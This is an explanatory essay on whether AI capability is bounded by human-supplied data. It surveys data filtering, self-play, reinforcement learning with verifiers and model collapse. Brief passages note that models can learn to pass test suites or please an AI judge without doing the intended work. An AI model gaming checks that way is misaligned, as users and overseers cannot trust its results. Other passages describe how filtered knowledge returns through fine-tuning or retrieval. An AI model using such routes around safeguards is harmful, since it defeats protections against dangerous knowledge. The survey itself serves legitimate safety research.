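The filtered models scored at or near the level of guessing when the options were hidden, but still about ten points above it when the options were shown. Their general scores barely changed. Some of the ten-point margin may come from test technique, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on the harder test, so its knowledge was modest to begin with, and the filter removed nearly all of it.

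The filtered models also resisted learning the withheld subject later. When the researchers trained the finished models on it for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text didn't give them the missing knowledge either.

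This fits the information limit well. A safeguard added after pretraining usually leaves the knowledge in the weights and trains the model not to use it, so a little retraining can bring it out again. A filtered model has to learn the subject from documents that somebody supplies. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms and suspect that good documents would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

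In one experiment, the researchers had another language model rewrite the withheld papers with errors in them, then trained filtered models on the result, expecting to reduce the models' knowledge of the subject further. The false papers often raised the models' scores instead. A thoroughly falsified paper can't teach true facts, so the researchers think the models became familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. If they are right, a score a few points above guessing is weak evidence that a model has learned facts about the subject.

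Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Where withholding information does limit a model, it therefore mainly limits the facts the model knows, and a developer can't make a model well behaved just by keeping bad examples out of its training data.

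### Filtering one token at a time

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases, and discarding all those documents would also remove a lot of good English. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. Their filter replaces each unwanted token with a blank marker, and training ignores the model's errors in predicting that marker. In a milder version, the model can still read the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

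The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities even without a filter, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related. The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. On common health questions, the filtered models mostly wrote nonsense. One said that factors such as a red eye can cause a red eye, and another said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

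Rathi and Radford summarise the effect as a compute slowdown, which was over 7,000 times for token filtering in the largest models and about 30 times for document filtering. To calculate it, you measure the filtered model's loss on medical text, and then work out how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

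The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. The slowdown increased with model size with each kind of filter.

The figure of 7,000 may be imprecise because it probably comes from extending a trend line beyond the models in the series. In this kind of training, computing grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so a seven-thousandth of the computing corresponds to a model with about 20 million parameters, smaller than any in the series. The gap between 7,000 and 30 is still much too large to be an artifact of the method.

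The 7,000-fold slowdown is a comparison of two models on one kind of text. It doesn't mean that a filtered model would master medicine if its developer spent 7,000 times as much on the same filtered data, or that teaching the model medicine afterwards would be 7,000 times as hard.

Token filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even slightly more errors made the filter much less effective. Filtering more aggressively and training larger models partly made up for a poor classifier, but the models lost some of their other knowledge as a result.

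The filtered models could still recognise medical text. After extra training in declining medical questions, models trained with token removal declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they rarely declined anything else. Rathi and Radford think that to recognise medical text, a filtered model only has to detect that the words are unlike those it trained on. The filtered model was worse at telling one branch of medicine from another.

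### How much it takes to teach the subject afterwards

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much text it takes to restore a withheld subject. They also withheld medicine, from models of up to about 1 billion parameters, by removing documents, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20% of the tokens. Then they trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. After filtering alone, their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

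DETER is meant to raise that number. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, it adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With DETER, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, while the smallest needed three times as many. The model's general abilities changed little, though it got somewhat worse at biology. Strictly speaking, the extra resistance isn't evidence for the information limit, because DETER uses the removed documents to change the weights instead of only withholding them.

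Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small. Every method they tried failed, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted relearning through 300 million tokens of training. The two studies used different models and documents, but the difference in what they measured probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve quickly as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to specific questions. A model could probably learn to sound like a medical journal long before it knew which drug treats which disease. What a system can bring about depends more on knowing such facts, so *Deep Ignorance* is the better guide to how long withheld information stays withheld.

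### What these models are too small to show

Frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at any given time, are far more capable than any of these models. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, and say that their models don't compete with other open models of similar size. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering gets more effective as models grow is encouraging, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from a few examples that it finds with a search tool. An experiment on models with 1.8 billion parameters can't rule this out, because models that small lack this ability. Rathi and Radford want the trend tested beyond 7 billion parameters.

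The use of stand-in subjects is a separate weakness. Medicine is a huge field with its own vocabulary, so text about it should be fairly easy to find. Dangerous knowledge may be a small part of several ordinary sciences, and people would have to decide where it begins. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by using an existing test to define the subject. Rathi and Radford point out that a filter detects text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as the text that makes a model good at it, so the filter could miss influential passages.

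The tests also measure facts and fluency, not whether a model can complete a project. A randomised trial has separately tested whether a model's knowledge helps a novice at a laboratory bench. Filtering can't withhold a skill that a system learns through self-play, because there are no records of it to remove.

### What happens when someone supplies the passage

Retrieval can make up for much of what a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 abstracts from biology papers. They had a language model write a question about each one that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well in the open-book test, which gives a model the abstract along with the question, while the closed-book test gives it only the question. They had learned to read from all the other documents in their training data, and they could apply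 that skill to a subject the filter had removed.

The open-book test is easy because the answer is in the passage. It shows that a filtered model can find and repeat a fact, but not whether it can plan with a body of knowledge it has only just seen. Even so, the result exposes a serious gap in the information limit if "information people give it" means only pretraining data. The limit still holds if that phrase includes everything the model reads while it works, but then a developer has to keep enforcing the limit after pretraining.

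Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did hold up in the open-book test. Models with this training tended to miss the answer even when the passage they were given contained it. They had the information but often couldn't use it, so circuit breaking isn't a limit on information. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood every test.

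O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can look up dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little. That is reasonable for questions like the ones in the open-book test, where one passage contains the answer. It is less convincing when the task requires finding and comparing hundreds of passages, which a model can do much faster than a person. The argument also assumes that the model is helping someone. If an agent is pursuing a task on its own, it hardly matters that a person could have run the same search, because no person was going to run it.

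They also remark that a provider could use this weakness to its advantage by filtering a subject out of the pretraining data, keeping the material in a separate database, and opening that database only to users it trusts. A researcher with a good reason to ask about viruses would then get informed answers that other users would not. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect that a developer could make the fully capable model by adding the withheld material to the filtered one, without starting again.

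Either scheme turns an information limit into a permission limit, because the information the model can use depends on who is logged in. The protection is therefore only as good as the checks on users and the security of their accounts. It also works only if the provider runs the model on its own computers, since someone with a copy of an open-weight model can connect it to any database they like. If the withheld facts are also on the internet, the provider has to restrict the model's search tool too.

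Rathi and Radford give another reason for filtering, which applies even when a model can make up for what it lacks. A model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length in writing, which gives automatic monitors more evidence of what the user is after. Withholding information may therefore make a system easier to monitor, even when it no longer prevents the system from doing the task.

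### Models use retrieved knowledge less well than they could

In an open-book test, the model gets only the right passage, while a model with a search tool has to pick out what it needs from several results, often in the middle of a long task. Programming offers a natural experiment because software libraries keep changing after a model's pretraining ends, so the changes are missing from its pretraining data without anyone having to filter them out.

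*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,670 programming tasks built around 856 functions, nearly all of which library developers had added or changed after 2023. It includes only tasks that its main test model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had failed three times out of three without help. When the model was given the right function's name and inputs, examples of its use, a description and its source code, it solved 71.4% of the tasks. It solved 67.2% with only the examples, but 3.2% with only a description of how the function works. The description was accurate and about the right function, so the model's success depended on what kind of information it received, not just on whether it received any.

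Liu and colleagues then searched a collection of notes on many functions and gave the model the five closest matches. Its accuracy fell well below its accuracy with notes on the right function alone, and a gap remained even on tasks where the right notes were among the five. Training the model on other functions helped it with unfamiliar ones, but mainly when it also had the notes. The training seems to have improved its ability to use information it is given.

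When a model receives information can also affect how well it uses it. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that reason in writing, search once, and then answer. The researchers varied how much each model wrote before it searched, and made sure the results always included every document it needed. All three models did worse the more they had written beforehand. The researchers think a model's earlier reasoning distorts how it processes the new documents, and measurements of one model's attention support this.

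In both studies, the models' search results contained the right information, but the models often failed to use it well. The models were fairly small, with at most about 32 billion parameters. The weakness looks fixable, because Yu and colleagues got large improvements, up to 37.6 percentage points, just by placing a copy of the documents before the model's reasoning as well as after it. A developer who relies on data filtering may get some extra protection from models' poor use of search results, but shouldn't count on it lasting.

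### Working out what nobody wrote down

Even if a filter removes every statement of a fact, the remaining documents may still imply it, and a model may be able to work it out from them.

An experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) suggested that models can sometimes infer information withheld from their training data. The researchers gave five cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and trained versions of GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. No statement gave a coded city's real name, every known city was at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers had made the distances slightly inaccurate. They then asked the models which country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there. The models consistently beat the baseline without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

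Some 5,000 inexact distances are far more than enough to locate the city, since two exact distances usually narrow a place down to two points on the globe and a third shows which one is right. Surprisingly, training on distances alone connected the code name to what the model had already learned about Paris. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them, which suggests that the ability grows with the model.

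This result falls far short of showing that a model could reconstruct a dangerous technique from harmless textbooks. The hints were thousands of statements in a few similar forms, all attached to one label, and the model already knew Paris well. Hints about a withheld fact would usually be fewer and more varied, and nothing would mark them as belonging together. The researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complicated patterns, and leave open whether it mattered in practice for the models of the time.

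*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the opposite result on what looks like an easier problem. The researchers trained models on facts about invented people, for example that one was born in 2003 and that another was born in the same year as the first. They made sure the model had learned both facts, then asked for the second person's birth year. Their main test model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. On yes-or-no questions of the same kind, it was right 50 to 52% of the time. When the researchers put the same facts in the prompt, it was right 85 to 100% of the time.

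Placing the two facts next to each other in the training data hardly helped, and neither did training on worked examples of the reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model can reason well enough but has trouble retrieving the facts it needs from its weights. It did improve on one kind of question after they trained it to state the relevant facts before answering.

The two studies are compatible. In the city experiment, thousands of examples all pushed the weights towards the same conclusion about a familiar place. In the birth-year experiment, the model had to find two separate facts about strangers and combine them when answering. Filtering is therefore more likely to fail when a subject leaves traces in a great many documents than when it could be pieced together from only two.

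A later experiment gave mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on examples of their replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and always wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in one chatbot's style, as if it had given the replies itself, and asked for its name. It could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two. After a conversation in Axolotl's style, it was less likely than before to call itself Axolotl. A smaller version of GPT-4o struggled with all three.

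None of these tests let the model search, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. On some questions, Hu and colleagues' model went from guessing to nearly perfect once both facts were in the prompt, and a search tool can put facts there. An agent that identifies a possible connection between two papers can fetch both and read them together, even if it learned neither in training. Filtering its pretraining data may keep it from identifying that connection, but none of these experiments measured that.

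## Experiments in which systems learn without human examples

If a system can learn a task without records of how people do it, filtering out those records can't prevent it from learning the task. For such a task, AI is not limited by the information people give it, if "information" means those records. Board games were the first clear cases.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players use stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that expert data may limit how well a system trained on it can perform. Their next program, AlphaGo Zero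 (2017), used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes in the position and the last few moves. It outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1, its estimate of who will win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program tries out 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
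2. **Play.** It counts how often it tried each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The program picks its move using π, and it plays both sides.
3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. **Learn.** Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

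loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises it for differing from the search, and the last keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search stronger. A new version replaced the current best one for generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

Samuel's checkers program learned from looking ahead in much the same way. The search works out some consequences of the rules, and the network stores them so that the next search can start from there. The result z ties this learning to how games actually end. Without it, the network would only learn to match searches based on its own predictions.

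AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The match with Master doesn't isolate the effect of human examples, because Master also used board features that people had designed. Silver and colleagues ran a better test by training a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Without self-play afterwards, learning from human examples limited how strong the network became.

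AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually favored some variations that nobody had known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### What people still supplied

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. That is true of knowledge about how to play well. The researchers did supply other things, and their paper lists most of them:

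- the rules, including which moves are legal in every position
- a perfect simulator, which used those rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves
- a definition of winning, with a scoring system chosen because it gives a clear result even when players stop early
- the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value

They also chose the kind of network, which they took from work on image recognition, and tuned the search settings.

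Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, shortened the list. Their program, AlphaZero, made no use of rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess anyway, and it used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A separate copy learned each game. They matched the copies against a leading program in each:

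| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. It won while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it had learned which positions were worth examining.

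The four-hour figure understates how much practice the system had, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million. Self-play replaces human examples with an enormous amount of practice, which is only this easy to generate when a computer can simulate the whole task exactly.

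### How a model can beat the players it copies

A system that has only human examples can also do better than the people who produced them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models weren't given the board or the rules, and they didn't search. Each model learned only from games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

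A prediction model estimates the probability that players in its data would make each possible move, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among those moves. At temperature 1, it plays each move with the estimated probability. Near temperature 0, it nearly always plays the most likely move. At low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

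Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose that a position offers two moves, one good and one bad, and that each player picks the good one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three players pick it is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

More voters do better:

| Players voting | Chance that the majority picks the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
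| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | about 98% |

No player in the group is right more than 60% of the time, but a model that has learned how often they choose each move, and always plays the most common one, is right nearly every time. At temperature 1, the model would choose moves as often as the players do, so it would also make their mistakes 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player contributes equally to every position, a model that exactly reproduces the players' combined move frequencies can't beat the best player among them.

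A majority vote is no more accurate than a single player when all the players make the same mistakes. If every player gets the same four positions in ten wrong and the rest right, each is right 60% of the time, and so is the majority, however many people vote. If each player is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three is right only 35% of the time.

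Something like this may explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like a player rated 2000 who makes random slips. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they could measure variety only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, and they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

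The gain came mostly from a few positions in each game, probably the ones where a weak player would blunder. So although the gain is real, it consists of moves that many of the players already knew. Zhang and colleagues say their work gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways a model can outperform its sources. It can learn which sources to copy on each subject, since lawyers write more about law than other people do, and it can combine facts that no single source knew together. They tested these, along with majority voting, using invented facts and simulated experts. In the majority-vote version, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The right answer usually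 got the most votes because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities. If there had been only two options, experts who were wrong 80% of the time would usually have outvoted the right answer.

Copying the right source works only if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. Where a misconception is popular and experts write little about it, the model will learn the misconception.

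### Why imitating text should level off

A language model in pretraining is in the same position as these chess models, but it learns from far more sources and about far more subjects. Two things suggest that it can't keep improving this way forever.

One is that its returns diminish. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula for the best loss that a model can reach with an amount of computing C, measured in arithmetic operations:

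loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 measures how much of the text remains unpredictable no matter how much computing is used. The model is about 0.42 above that floor with 10²² operations, 0.20 above with 10²⁴, and 0.10 above with 10²⁶, so each hundredfold increase in computing roughly halves the remaining possible improvement. Gundlach and colleagues explain that a model needs only a limited number of abilities to predict human text, and that larger models learn increasingly narrow and rare ones.

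The formula describes loss rather than usefulness, and a rare ability can be very useful. Getting close to the lowest possible loss would also take more than an average person's knowledge, since the text includes the results of experiments and the endings of murder mysteries. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on model-generated text, because these change what the model is learning.

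The other problem is that the text may run out. The updated version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that developers will be training on about as much text as people have publicly written at some point between 2026 and 2032. In its summary of the update, published under the same title, the research group Epoch AI estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

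The date is plausible from simple arithmetic. Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, says training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Three more years at that rate gives:

15 trillion × 2.7³ ≈ 295 trillion

That would use up the stock in 2027. But the original 2022 paper wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Epoch AI later raised its estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good as books and scientific papers, and because models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

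Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately either. Developers could train larger models on the same text, and Epoch AI estimates that the gains could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing before they levelled off. Developers could also use images and video, which might increase the stock of data tenfold or more, though it is unclear how much a model learns about subjects like chemistry from videos of everyday scenes. A third option is to have models write new text.

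### What happens when models learn from their own output

Text from a model can't contain more information about the world than the model had, by the data processing inequality, and it can easily contain less. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that models get worse over several generations if each trains on text from the one before, an effect called model collapse. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, summarise the main cause as a loss of rare material. Each generation learns from a new finite sample of text, which underrepresents what is rare.

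Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions some rare disease. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease and can't include it in the next model's training data. Common subjects rarely disappear this way, so the models' output becomes more and more uniform.

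Satharasi and Iyengar looked for signs of this in English Wikipedia articles from 2013 to 2025 and found that the articles had become steadily more alike, starting years before ChatGPT. They attribute the early rise in similarity to older neural networks used for translation, but Wikipedia's editors also adopted more templates and style rules over the same period, so the trend is weak evidence about collapse.

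The original experiments mostly replaced each generation's data with the output of the last, which developers don't have much reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stops growing if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. The rare disease then stays in the data, however many generated documents omit it. This addresses the collapse but doesn't explain how a model could improve by training on its own output. For a model to improve that way, something other than the model has to sort the good output from the bad.

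### Training with a verifier instead of examples

A verifier can do this sorting. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason from problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions. The model attempted each problem several times, and a program checked whether the final answers were right. Each attempt then got a score relative to the others:

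advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything the model wrote in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

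On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek used a majority vote, taking the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model learned to write much longer reasoning and recheck its steps, although nobody had shown it how. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because the verifier checked only the answer and the format.

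This kind of training needs little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. That is very roughly 100,000 tokens of practice for every token that people supplied. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch, R1-Zero started from a base model that had already been trained on a large part of the internet, including a lot of mathematics.

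*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems too. One model both set the problems and solved them. The solver had to predict a short program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit some examples. The system checked each answer by running the program. As problem-setter, the model earned a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeded. A problem solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75, while one solved every time earned 0. This pushed the model to set problems that were difficult but still solvable.

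Zhao and colleagues reported that their model did better on average in coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. Only the last stage of its training was done without human examples. People still supplied the pretraining data, the programming language and the computer that ran the programs.

### Whether this training adds abilities

Reinforcement learning may just make a model more reliable at things it could already do, because the model learns only from attempts that succeed. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues argued that this is mostly what happens.

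They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The base model solves an easy one 40% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy ones 90% of the time and never solves the hard ones. Their scores would be:

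| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 59% | over 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model looks more than twice as good as the base model with one attempt, but only half as good with 256. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had a great many. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

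This would fit well with the claim that AI is limited by the information people give it, since pretraining would set the limit on what a model can do and the verifier would only help the model get closer to it. There are good objections, though.

A model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found that the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their count also contains errors.

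Yue and colleagues may also have tested models that hadn't trained for long enough. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed every time. It gained most where the base model had been weakest and little where it was already strong. These results partly support both sides, since the training mainly sharpened existing abilities in familiar mathematics but seems to have added some ability on unfamiliar puzzles.

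Pass@k is also a strange way to define what a model can do. A program that plays Go at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, so its pass@k would approach 100% with enough attempts. By that definition, AlphaGo Zero could already do at the start everything it learned to do in 40 days of training. Pass@k is informative for a few hundred attempts, but it measures how easily a model can find an answer, not whether the answer was in some sense already in the model.

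For an agent, the difference between sharpening an ability and adding one may hardly matter. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 40% of the time, it completes the task about once in 90 million tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about one time in eight. Nobody can run 90 million tries on a live computer network, or tell which one worked unless something checks the results. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly increase what a system can do in practice, even if Yue and colleagues are right that it only sharpens existing abilities.

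### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalised from these results in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI has made great progress by imitating people, but that high-quality human data is running out and imitation can't lead to discoveries beyond what people understand. They expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world such as heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

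They also have a good argument against relying on human reasoning. A model trained to imitate the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. However well it argued, it would have needed to make predictions and observe the results to do better. Some of what people believe now could also be wrong, and a model that imitates it would need to test it in the same way.

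Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker gives a result almost immediately and is practically never wrong. A system that gave health advice and learned from heart rate would have less reliable feedback, because exercise, illness, coffee and faulty sensors all affect the readings. It would need to observe many people for a long time to learn which of its suggestions had helped. Silver and Sutton think agents could make up for this by learning models of the world. They may be right, but the accuracy of those models would be limited by the observations used to learn them.

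What people allow an AI system to do also matters more when it learns from experience than when it learns from text, because it can learn from experience only where people let it act. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents work on their own for long periods.

### Mathematics in October 2026

Mathematics is the best current test of whether language models can go beyond what humans have recorded, because a proof checker can verify whether a proof is valid. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't made public. According to The Next Web, they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

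Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. As of 7 October, mathematicians had had one day to read the manuscripts, so the results without Lean proofs are best treated as unconfirmed claims.

A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as someone entered them. If a definition is slightly wrong, the program may have proved something easier than the title suggests. The proof also doesn't show whether the result is new or important. People still have to check the definitions, assumptions, novelty and importance, although that usually takes far less work than checking a long proof.

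If even a modest share of the formally checked results are both new and correctly stated, the model has produced theorems that weren't in any document, and the records version of the information limit is false for parts of mathematics. These theorems follow from axioms that people wrote down, so they don't violate the data processing inequality. The model presumably learned from human mathematics first, so the results are evidence that a system can go beyond human records but don't show that it can do without them.

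### Where verifiers exist

Systems have gone furthest beyond human examples in games, formal proofs and many programming problems, where results are easy to check. For the same reason, Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked solutions to become especially valuable as training data.

Parts of computer security also have verifiers, because a system can check whether a login worked or a program crashed. It can practise on copies of real software as often as its developer likes, without anyone supplying examples of successful attacks. Filtering training data therefore offers less protection here than in biology.

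Success is harder to check in most programming tasks than in a login. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought of, and a model can learn to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. Samuel's warning about give-away checkers applies to any such system, because if winning is defined wrongly, training makes the program better at achieving the wrong goal.

Other work can't be checked automatically, such as predicting whether a treaty will hold, deciding whether a company should enter a new market or assessing whether an essay is good. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but its assessments are based largely on human text, so this brings back the limits of imitation. A system can also learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly, whether or not they are good. For some of these questions the outcome eventually becomes known, but that may take ten years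 and provide only one result to learn from.

Scientific problems can be harder than games to learn without data collected by people. In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped that methods like AlphaGo Zero's would help with protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem a few years later, but it learned from a public database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Go can be simulated perfectly in a few lines of code, whereas proteins had no comparable simulator, and checking a predicted structure for a new protein still requires a physical experiment.

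## Laboratory trials of knowledge that must come from the physical world

Biologists had to grow protein crystals and fire X-rays at them to work out the first protein structures. Much of what people want to know about medicine, materials and machines still requires experiments, which take time, equipment and permission.

### What would limit a very capable system

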